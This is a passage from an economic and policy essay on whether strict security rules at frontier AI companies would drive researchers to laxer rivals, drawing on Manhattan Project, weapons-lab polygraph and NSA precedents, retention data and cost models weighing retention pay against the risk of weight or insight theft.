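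Edward Condon left Westinghouse to be Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, but resigned after about six weeks, following an argument with Groves about whether Los Alamos could discuss plutonium with the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In his resignation letter he called the extreme concern with security "morbidly depressing" and mentioned the censorship of mail and telephone calls. He returned to Westinghouse, which had a senior job for him. Groves suspected that Condon really left because he feared the project would fail.

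Condon is the closest historical match to the researcher in the talent argument, because he was a senior scientist who left over security rules and had a good employer to go back to. Hardly any other leading scientist left before the war ended. Within a year or so after that, the staff fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000, although the rules had not become stricter. The purpose that had made the rules bearable was gone and universities were hiring again, but we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

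### Lie detectors at the weapons laboratories

Around 2000 the United States tightened security at Los Alamos and its two sister laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. The government had accused Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of mishandling nuclear secrets, and Congress responded in 1999 by ordering polygraph tests for staff in sensitive programmes. It widened the order in 2000, after two computer drives with weapons data went missing at Los Alamos for several weeks. By 2003 the rules potentially covered more than 20,000 people.

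Scientists had a good technical reason to resent polygraph tests. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees. An honest scientist would have roughly a one-in-six chance of failing, which would put their career at risk. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening employees.

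The evidence on morale is fairly strong. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress whom the energy secretary asked to investigate the missing drives, reported in September 2000 that the affair had devastated morale and productivity at Los Alamos. The evidence on recruitment is weaker. James Glanz reported in the New York Times in July 2000 that Asian and Asian-American scientists were avoiding jobs at the weapons laboratories, and that some academic groups had called for a boycott. They were objecting to racial profiling after Lee's arrest, which a polygraph rule could worsen but did not cause.

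Nobody seems to have published a count of people who left because of the polygraph. It would be hard to separate the polygraph's effect from those of the criminal investigations, the bad publicity and the technology boom, which was drawing away computer specialists everywhere. Weapons designers had few other places to go, because the only other American laboratories doing that work had the same rule, but computer scientists could go to Silicon Valley. The talent argument would therefore predict losses mainly among computer scientists, whose skills were closest to those of today's AI researchers. The government eventually retreated here too, when the Department of Energy proposed in 2003 to cut mandatory screening to about 4,500 people.

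The National Security Agency (NSA) tightened its rules after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency began to treat every individual as a possible risk, monitored people extensively and required two people to approve sensitive decisions. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015, and that private companies were eager to hire them for far more money. The newspaper's sources blamed pay, low morale and an unpopular reorganisation. The stricter rules may have lowered morale, but nobody has shown by how much.

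### What trading firms do instead

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as an example of private companies that keep secrets well. They compete fiercely for mathematicians and programmers, many of whom could also work in AI, and their staff accept a good deal of control. Firms record business messages, watch employees' personal trades and limit access to code. Many also require people who resign to wait months, often a year or more, before joining a competitor, and pay them during that time. California law rules out most such agreements.

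Staff who dislike these conditions have few laxer competitors to move to, because American financial regulators require firms to keep business messages and track personal trading. People also know the terms before they join. The case therefore shows that very able people will accept surveillance for high pay, at least when everyone in the industry works under it. It does not show what would happen if a company imposed the rules on staff who had joined without them.

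These firms also do not always keep their secrets. In April 2024 Jane Street, one of the most successful, sued two of its former traders and the direct competitor they had joined, the hedge fund Millennium. It alleged that they had taken a strategy for trading Indian options that earned about $1 billion in 2023. Jane Street paid extremely well, but the two men were not bound by non-compete agreements. The parties settled that December. No public evidence suggests that the traders left over security. Jane Street's loss came from ordinary departures, which strict rules on travel or remote work would not have prevented.

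## Whether laxer rivals can take those who leave

The two Jane Street traders had a direct competitor ready to hire them. The talent argument depends on AI researchers having one too, and on that competitor having looser security rules. Rivals clearly want these researchers, but it is less clear how much looser their rules are and how many of a company's secrets each departing researcher would take.

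### A few employers with enough chips

A researcher who wants to train the most capable models has perhaps six or seven possible employers outside China: the five frontier developers, Microsoft and possibly Amazon. Hardly anyone else can afford the chips. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026.

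Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026. Late in 2025 one co-founder left for Meta, and in January 2026 three members of the founding team went back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, suggest several reasons, none of them security. The start-up could not match the cash that larger companies paid, its shares were riskier, it may have been short of chips, and its product plans were unclear. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else.

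If a start-up with $2 billion struggles to keep researchers, most people who leave a frontier developer over its rules will probably want to go to another frontier developer. The most senior people are an exception, because they can raise money themselves. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had already started Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion. A company of that size could hardly run SL4, so its rules are almost certainly laxer than a large developer's, but its founders give up a lot of computing power.

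Those who stay in the market can get enormous offers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years in 2025, and Kahn and Goldman mention reports of offers in the billions. Google and Meta also let some recruits turn their shares into cash within months. But Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

Dario Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that his staff were staying anyway, as OODA Loop noted. As chief executive he has an incentive to say so, but the retention figures support his claim.

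### How often researchers move

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that uses its own database of career histories to help the start-ups it invests in. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) put retention at 80 percent for Anthropic, 78 for Google DeepMind, 67 for OpenAI and 64 for Meta. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains the measure as the share of recruits still at the company at the end of their second year. If recruits left at a steady rate, Anthropic would lose about 11 percent of them a year, DeepMind 12, OpenAI 18 and Meta 20.

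These rates cover employees in general, and Meta's covers the whole company, so they are weak evidence about the few researchers who know the most. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and young for a reliable estimate. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (June 2026) has no retention figures for individual AI companies. It puts attrition at about 9 percent among engineers, compared with 13 percent in sales and design.

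The newest figures by company come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported them in August. In 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve of these workers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to two. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

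A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Growth is arrivals minus departures, so

departures as a share of opening headcount = growth ÷ (ratio − 1)

OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97 percent a year and Anthropic's by 152 percent. Combined with the ratios, these growth rates imply that roughly 21 percent left OpenAI in a year and 7 percent left Anthropic. The estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone. SignalFire's figures, from a different database, put the two companies in the same order.

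Researchers who leave a frontier developer mostly go to another one. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. They also tend to move in groups. Two of John Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, followed him to Anthropic, and Zeki's founder described researchers who set up companies and bring friends with them. If strict rules drove out one admired team leader, the company could also lose several people who didn't much mind the rules.

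### Are the rivals laxer?

Companies don't publish the rules a researcher would notice most, such as whether staff may bring a phone to their desk or must ask permission to travel, so outsiders can compare only their published frameworks. *All the labs AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, lists access controls and monitoring for Anthropic, controls based on RAND's levels for Google DeepMind, and layered defences and access management for OpenAI. These are much the same kinds of measure under different names.

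The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found larger differences in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by early June. Their grades for safety frameworks cover how a company identifies and handles dangerous risks in general, and security is only one part of that.

| Developer | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
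|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | C- | 64% | 3 in 2025 |
| xAI | D | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic has the best-graded framework and also keeps its staff best. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). If strictness were already driving researchers away, more of them should be leaving Anthropic for its rivals. But four companies are a very small sample, and Anthropic has also offered fast growth and shares that became extremely valuable. A framework can also be strict on paper without changing anyone's daily work.

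An example from Europe fits neither pattern. According to Zeki, DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, while Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most. Among the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute's panel, Anthropic received the highest overall grade and Mistral, which has published no safety framework, received the lowest. Researchers choosing between these employers were probably not thinking about security frameworks.

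Zeki's researchers think one secrecy rule, DeepMind's tighter review of papers, may have weakened its appeal, as its staff losses coincided with the change. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. At least 60 percent of those who left went to three companies, and two of those, Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their own best methods secret, which also counts against the review as the main cause.

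Most developers' security seems to be around SL3 or below, so a researcher who dislikes locked-down laptops would gain little today by switching companies. If one company went to SL4 alone, all its rivals would be laxer, including those with the best models and the most chips, and a researcher who wanted to keep working from home could choose among them. The talent argument would therefore apply to the first company to reach SL4, even though it applies to no company now.

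That company could not count on its rivals to follow. The institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development, so they will probably hedge on SL4 too.

### What slows a move

Unvested shares are the commonest obstacle. In the comparison of North and South, they made up most of *k*, the cost of moving. But South can pay that cost itself. If South offers an extra sum *b* to someone at North, the researcher leaves when

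*c* + *b* > *v* + *k*

The invented researcher from that example would pay $200,000 to avoid North's strict rules, valued its security at $50,000 and would forfeit $400,000 in shares by leaving. South would have to offer more than $250,000 to hire them. Without the strict rules, *c* and *v* would both be zero and South would have to offer more than $400,000, so the rules reduce the offer South needs to make by $150,000.

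A $400,000 discount makes no difference for a researcher with a $250 million offer, whom South could have hired anyway. It matters more for someone South wants but would not pay an extra $400,000 to hire. A company with strict rules may therefore lose more good researchers than stars, unless stars dislike the rules in proportion to their pay, in which case the discount would run to millions.

Employers have also been making shares less of an obstacle to leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped the rule that new employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest. A recruit who finds the security rules intolerable in the first month therefore loses less by leaving.

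California removes another obstacle to hiring a rival's staff by voiding nearly all non-compete agreements, including, since 2024, those signed in other states. British courts will enforce such an agreement if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had held some of its British staff to non-compete terms of up to a year and paid them while they waited. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research leader who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape these terms.

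Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. This created a natural experiment. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors and found that job changes fell by about 8 percent compared with states that still refused to enforce the agreements. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialities. Non-competes therefore reduced movement, but fairly weakly. This is consistent with DeepMind's experience, where people kept leaving despite their non-compete terms.

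A waiting period also protects insights by letting them go out of date. The best methods from a year ago may need nearly three times as much computing power as the newest ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

Lawsuits are the remaining obstacle. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he copied confidential files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by former employees and not by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to amend it. Apple is also suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Axios reports that Apple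 accuses OpenAI of using internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

These cases probably deter people from taking files, but they do much less to stop researchers from using what they remember. California courts refuse to block someone from a new job merely because it would be hard to do without using the old employer's secrets, so a researcher who takes no files faces little legal risk.

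### When most of OpenAI threatened to leave

The clearest sign that many researchers could move at once came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it would have jobs for all of them. Days later Altman was chief executive again and most of the board had gone.

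The dispute was about who should run the company, not about security rules. But companies presumably remember from it that a rival with enough money and chips could offer, over a weekend, to hire nearly all of a frontier developer's staff, and that the threat alone could make a board give way.

Several things made the threat unusually easy to organise. Staff all learned of the dismissal on the same day and could follow the same leader. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion depended on the company holding together. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the researchers could have continued much the same work there. Nobody had to carry out the threat, and Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressed to sign and had no wish to work for Microsoft.

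Strict security would probably not produce a revolt like this, because a company would introduce it over months and the rules would affect some people far more than others. A revolt could happen if a company announced searches, travel approvals and an end to home working on the same day.

### A departure is also a leak

RAND's 2026 study lists six ways a lab can lose insights, beyond those RAND had already listed for weights, and one of them is through former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that people who leave may pass on what they know out of conviction, to advance their careers or by accident, and that many do not realise how much of it is secret. If a researcher leaves North for South, North's insight is only as safe as South's SL3 security, and a foreign intelligence service that cannot get into North can try South.

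This strengthens the talent argument less than it seems to, because researchers leave under lax rules too. In the earlier example of 500 people with access to sensitive insights, 50 left in a normal year and a rule as unpopular as a return-to-office order added seven. Dropping the strict rule would prevent at most seven leaks, while better exit rules would apply to all 57 departures. The danger from former employees is therefore mainly a reason for better exit rules, unless strict security drives out far more people than the office orders did.

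RAND's exit measures start at SL1 with confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights. At SL2 the company promptly cuts off access for anyone who leaves, collects their devices, confirms that no data remain in their personal accounts and reminds them of their obligations. These measures are cheap and hardly affect anyone who stays.

However, exit measures cannot make anyone forget what they know, and they can come too late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited. He uploaded the company's files while he still worked there, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Monitoring uploads, which is part of ordinary security rather than exit rules, offered a better chance of stopping him.

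Compartmentalization reduces what a leaver can remember, because each person has seen less. If strict security increases departures by 14 percent, the total secret knowledge that leavers take with them still falls if each knows at least 12 percent less than before, since 1.14 × 0.88 is about 1. If departures rise by 42 percent, each leaver has to know about 30 percent less. Separating teams' recipes and data could plausibly achieve that, although the estimate treats all secrets as equally valuable.

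The benefit of compartments takes time to arrive. People who resign in the first months still remember what they learned under the old rules, and those who most dislike the change are likely to leave then. A company could reduce the damage by setting up compartments about a year before it introduces searches and travel approvals, so that people who leave over those rules know less about its current work.

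## What it would cost to keep researchers under strict rules

Compartments limit what departing researchers can take with them, and extra pay would persuade some of them to stay. The last premise of the talent argument is that losing people hurts a company more than the extra security helps it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the damage from any particular theft, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets among its open research questions. Rough arithmetic can't settle whether the premise is true, but it can show which inputs matter most.

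### A simple model

Strict rules raise a company's costs in three ways. The company pays people extra to accept the rules, it replaces those who leave anyway, and its research goes more slowly. If *T* is the total for one year, then

*T* = *N* × *w* × *s* + *D* × *H* + *g* × *R*

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | People under the strict rules | 1,000 |
| *w* | Their average yearly pay, including shares | $1.5 million |
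| *s* | Share of pay they would give up to avoid the rules | 10% |
| *D* | Extra departures in a year | 14 |
| *H* | Cost of replacing one person | $1.5 million |
| *g* | Share of the year's research lost to slower work | 1% |
| *R* | Yearly spending on research | $19.2 billion |

Only *R* is a reported figure. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took it from OpenAI's audited accounts. The share *s* is defined as in the remote-work estimates, which were 15 to 25 percent for well-paid technical staff. Ten percent would suit researchers who already work in the office all week. *D* assumes that 100 of the 1,000 leave in a normal year and that strict rules raise this number by 14 percent, as return-to-office orders did. *H* (one year's pay) and *g* are guesses.

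With these inputs, retention pay is $150 million a year, replacing leavers costs $21 million and slower work costs $192 million, so *T* is $363 million.

Let *L* be the company's loss if a serious theft occurs. Strict rules pay for themselves when they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least *T* ÷ *L*. Anthropic's first public share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If a theft destroyed 1 percent of that value, *L* would be $15 billion, and strict rules would break even if they cut the yearly chance of theft by 2.4 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

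### Real pay and computing bills

Anthropic's accounts give a check on *w*. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir 2026) puts the average cost of an employee in the third quarter of 2026 at $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year, which implies roughly 5,300 employees. The average includes sales and support staff, so researchers with valuable knowledge presumably earn much more. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham 2026) reports that the arm's 110 staff cost £258 million in 2025, or roughly $3 million each.

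The next table changes one input at a time, but replacing a researcher always costs one year's pay. The money columns are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Retention pay | Replacing leavers | Slower work | Total | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 21 | 192 | 363 | 2.4 points |
| Pay as at Anthropic, $1.28 million | 128 | 18 | 192 | 338 | 2.3 points |
| Pay as at OpenAI's British arm, $3 million | 300 | 42 | 192 | 534 | 3.6 points |
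| People would give up 25% of pay | 375 | 21 | 192 | 588 | 3.9 points |
| Three times as many extra departures | 150 | 63 | 192 | 405 | 2.7 points |
| Research slows by 5% | 150 | 21 | 960 | 1,131 | 7.5 points |
| Rules cover 5,300 people | 795 | 111 | 192 | 1,098 | 7.3 points |

A large developer could easily afford any of these retention bills. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing power rented at short notice. At that rate, $150 million pays for less than three days of short-notice computing. The strong form of the talent argument,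 that no affordable pay would keep enough staff, therefore looks weak for the average researcher at a company of this size.

Slower work costs more than pay in most rows, because frontier developers spend much more on computing than on people. Staff made up about a tenth of Anthropic's operating expenses that quarter. But multiplying the slowdown by the whole research budget is crude and can overstate the loss. If researchers wait a day for approval while their colleagues' experiments keep the chips busy, the company loses only the waiting researchers' time. Losing 1 percent of the time of 1,000 researchers would cost $15 million in pay.

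The cost would be far higher if slower research delayed the whole business. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $106 million a week to $1.3 billion a week in the year to September 2026. If that growth had come one week later, the company would have earned about $1.2 billion less over the year, because an extra week at the old level would have replaced the final week. A 1 percent slowdown would have caused a delay of about half a week and cost roughly $600 million in revenue. The loss of profit would have been smaller, since Anthropic would not have had to pay to serve those customers.

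Estimates of the cost of a 1 percent slowdown range from $15 million to several hundred million. This uncertainty is larger than any about salaries. But slower work is a separate objection to strict security. The costs relevant to the talent argument are retention pay and replacements, which total $171 million in the starting case. Cutting the yearly chance of theft by 1.1 percentage points would justify that cost.

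### What the average hides

The formula *N* × *w* × *s* slightly underestimates retention pay, even on its own assumptions. Suppose a researcher would take a 25 percent pay cut to escape strict rules, and a laxer rival offers $5 million. If people care about proportional differences in pay, as the remote-work estimates assume, the strict employer has to offer $5 million ÷ 0.75, or $6.7 million, which is a third more. In general the necessary raise is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), which turns the starting bill of $150 million into $167 million.

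Unvested shares reduce the raise that existing staff need, but they do not help a company recruit new people.

By the same formula, someone who would give up 80 percent of their pay to avoid the rules needs a fivefold salary to accept them. As *s* approaches 100 percent, the necessary raise grows without limit, so no raise would keep some people. According to Kabir, a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026 after one year. The reason isn't public, so the departure isn't evidence about security rules, but it shows that a company can't count on money to keep everyone it wants.

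A company can lose researchers who won't accept strict rules, or it can exempt them. Exemptions would be awkward because the researchers with enough bargaining power to get one may also know the most. A better compromise might be to let these researchers work on projects that don't need the strictest protection.

A few researchers are also worth far more to a company than it pays them. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 would each cost the company $500 million by leaving, through delayed models and lost confidence. In the starting case, each researcher has an extra 1.4 percent chance of leaving each year, so the expected annual loss from those five is 5 × 1.4% × $500 million, or $35 million. That is more than the $21 million for replacing the others who leave. If those five were three times as likely to leave over the rules, the expected loss would be $105 million.

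The average number of departures understates the damage when people leave together. If an average of 14 extra people leave each year, independently of one another, the chance that 35 or more leave in a given year is under one in 100,000. If they leave in teams of seven, the average is still 14, but the chance of losing 35 or more rises to about one in twenty. (Both figures assume that departures, whether of individuals or teams, follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, unconnected events.) A company could therefore cope comfortably with an average year and still lose a whole line of research in a bad one.

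The company may also be unable to negotiate a separate premium with each researcher. If 100 researchers who each earn $5 million compare their pay, and the company ends up giving all of them the 60 percent premium that the most reluctant one demands, the premiums would total $300 million. The extra money would make researchers who hardly mind the rules less likely to leave for other reasons, since they would be paid more than at any rival.

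### How many people need strict rules

Covering only 100 people, with average pay of $5 million and *s* at 25 percent, takes $125 million a year in retention pay. Comparing this with the $150 million for 1,000 people is misleading because the 100 are probably among the 1,000. If the 1,000 earn $1.5 billion in all and the top 100 earn $500 million of it, the other 900 average about $1.1 million. Keeping everyone would then take $125 million for the top 100 and another $100 million for the rest, if the rest would give up 10 percent of their pay.

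| | Strict rules for all 1,000 | Strict rules for the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention pay | $225 million | $125 million |
| Replacing leavers | $21 million | $7 million |
| Slower work | $192 million | $19 million |
| Total | $438 million | $151 million |
| Break-even cut | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |

Narrow coverage cuts the total cost by about two-thirds, and more than half of the saving comes from slowing less of the research. The table is based on the assumption that slowing a tenth of the researchers slows a tenth of the research. If those 100 people run the experiments everyone else depends on, the whole company's work may still slow by 1 percent, which would raise the total for narrow coverage to $324 million.

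The number of people covered matters more than the other inputs because it varies the most. It could be anything from a few dozen to Anthropic's 5,300, a range of more than a hundredfold, and it affects all three kinds of cost. The two sourced figures for average pay differ by a factor of only about 2.5, as do the two values of *s*.

Aschenbrenner estimates that perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough, which would put a company near the bottom of that range. A 25 percent premium for 40 people paid $5 million a year each would cost $50 million a year. But a frontier developer has many breakthroughs to protect. Twenty secrets known to 40 people each would cover 800 people if the groups did not overlap. The same senior people work on several secrets, so the total would be lower, but it could still easily reach the hundreds.

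Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons to expect more people to have access. Insights spread through code, documents and conversation. Engineers and IT staff often need access to a method before the company can use it. Methods for training a new model, in particular, often have to be shared widely within research teams so that people can test and improve them. Executives also see summaries in slide presentations.

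The two positions are compatible, because Aschenbrenner counts the people who need the details and the RAND team describes everyone who can currently access them. A company has to separate its code and documents by who needs them before it can limit the strict rules to the smaller group. Otherwise, searching the bags of 40 people does little good, because 2,000 others can open the same files.

Strict rules for a few people protect some secrets better than others. The RAND team distinguishes insights that fit in a few sentences from systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code. If only a few people need a short idea, personal rules on them are the only protection, because there is nothing to intercept on the network. Stealing a huge training system requires copying a lot of files, which restrictions on everyone's work computers can catch without intruding on anyone's private life.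 Neither approach works well for a short idea that hundreds of people use every day.

Outsiders can also infer some insights from a company's products. The RAND team gives the example of the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A company that stopped guarding these insights, and those that go out of date within weeks, would have fewer people to keep under strict rules.

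### What a theft would cost the company

The reduction in theft risk needed to break even depends as much on *L*, the loss from a theft, as on *T*, and *L* is much harder to estimate. A lower bound might be the cost of building the stolen model, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. If the loss were $500 million, strict rules costing $363 million a year would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by 73 percentage points to break even, and no company could justify them on that basis. If a theft destroyed 10 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a cut of a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

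The right value of *L* depends on what the thief does. A foreign intelligence service that runs a stolen model for its own analysts takes no customers from the developer. A company that sells cheap access to the model does take customers, but it needs a lot of chips to serve them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stolen weights lose value if developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power for each answer, because a thief who wants to serve many users still has to pay for that computing power. The paper's calculation assumes that the computing power used in training levels off at about GPT-4's level, but training runs have kept growing, so the argument lowers *L* by less than it might seem.

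The loss is also likely to grow soon. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. That is close to the point when Aschenbrenner thought a theft would do the most harm.

A company can reduce its risk of theft by at most the risk it started with, which nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. It apparently does not count the leaks that RAND counted in 2024 as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of low risk if most thefts stay hidden. Suppose five developers each faced a 20 percent yearly chance of theft for three years. The chance of seeing no thefts would be about 4 percent if every theft became public,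 but 74 percent if only one in ten did.

Strict rules on staff may also reduce the chance by less than a company hopes. *T* leaves out the secure buildings, hardware and organisational changes that Thiergart and colleagues say take years to prepare. A company that imposed travel approvals and searches before its buildings and networks were ready would upset staff just as much but get only part of the protection. It would do better to start with the construction, which staff are unlikely to mind much.

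### Losses that fall on others

As Nevo argued, much of the damage from a theft would fall on people outside the company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief who runs a stolen model does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage its developer to deploy it safely. Suppose a theft would cost the company $15 billion and everyone else $135 billion, and strict rules would cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The rules would reduce the company's expected losses by $150 million a year but cost it $363 million, so it would be sensible for the company to refuse them. For society, including the company, the same $363 million would reduce expected losses by $1.5 billion. A government could make the rules worthwhile for the company by paying it a little over $213 million a year, far less than the $1.35 billion a year in expected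 losses that the rules would prevent for everyone else.

Not all companies care only about their shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The law does not say how much weight each gets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow its frontier work alone and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But a month later Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, which suggests that it will make some sacrifices of this kind.

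A leak does not always harm society more than it harms the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of whether developers should publish their weights, finds that a developer's interests can favour too much restriction as well as too little, because restricting access protects its subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. Similarly, if a cheaper training method leaks to a competitor in the same country, the company that invented it loses an advantage, but customers may get better products at lower prices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether the spread of general improvements like this is good or bad for society. The case for spending more on security than the company wants to is therefore strongest for weights and methods that would give a hostile state or a terrorist group a dangerous ability, and weak for ordinary trade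 secrets.

### Other ways to catch up

Rivals can also get some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from inside the company. In an advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone who can buy access to the stronger model can attempt it, so searching employees' bags does not prevent it.

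If a rival could cause a share *a* of the loss by distillation or its own research, security would save the company only (1 − *a*) × *L*. If *a* is one half, the break-even cut in the starting case doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 points. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute some of DeepSeek's success to its own improvements in method, but they caution that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for one training run left out its earlier research, and that analysts estimate it spent well over $500 million on hardware.

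Distillation can only copy models that outsiders can use, and it copies their behaviour without revealing the weights or the full training recipe. It therefore lowers the value of guarding a model already on sale much more than guarding one still in development. A company could respond by applying the strictest rules only to people who work on unreleased models, and relaxing those rules once the model and its methods are no longer new.

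## What changes if every company must follow the same rules

The talent argument depends on researchers being able to join a laxer rival, so its third premise would fail if every frontier developer had to work at SL4. The argument therefore supports common rules rather than lax ones if security is worth the burden when every company bears it and someone can make every company comply.

### Where a researcher could still go

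In the comparison of North and South, a researcher left North's strict rules when *c*, the money needed to put up with them, was greater than *v* + *k*, the value of working somewhere secure plus the cost of moving. If South adopts the same rules, moving there no longer avoids them. The researcher can escape only by leaving the covered companies altogether, for a university, an exempt start-up or another industry. Let *d* be what that costs in pay, computing power and interesting work. The researcher then leaves when

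*c* > *v* + *k* + *d*

In the earlier example, a researcher with vested shares wanted $200,000 to accept the rules, valued the security at $50,000 and lost $100,000 by moving. Going to a lax South was therefore worth $50,000. Under common rules, that researcher stays unless leaving frontier AI costs less than $50,000. For most researchers, it would cost many times that. The exceptions are those who are already rich and those who would refuse the rules at any salary.

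Strict security rules are just as unpleasant for researchers when every company has them. A company that adopts the rules alone has to pay researchers extra to accept them or lose those researchers. If all its rivals are equally strict, it can pay little or nothing extra, and researchers have to put up with the rules for little or no compensation. Companies would save much of the retention pay, which came to $150 million a year in the starting estimate. Researchers who oppose common rules for this reason are defending their own interests, but they would be worse off under those rules.

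### Ninety percent of a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls lab security a "tragedy of the commons" because a 10 percent slowdown would hurt one company acting alone but is worth accepting if every company bears it. He wants a lead of a year or two because he thinks a month or two would not leave enough time to make very capable systems safe.

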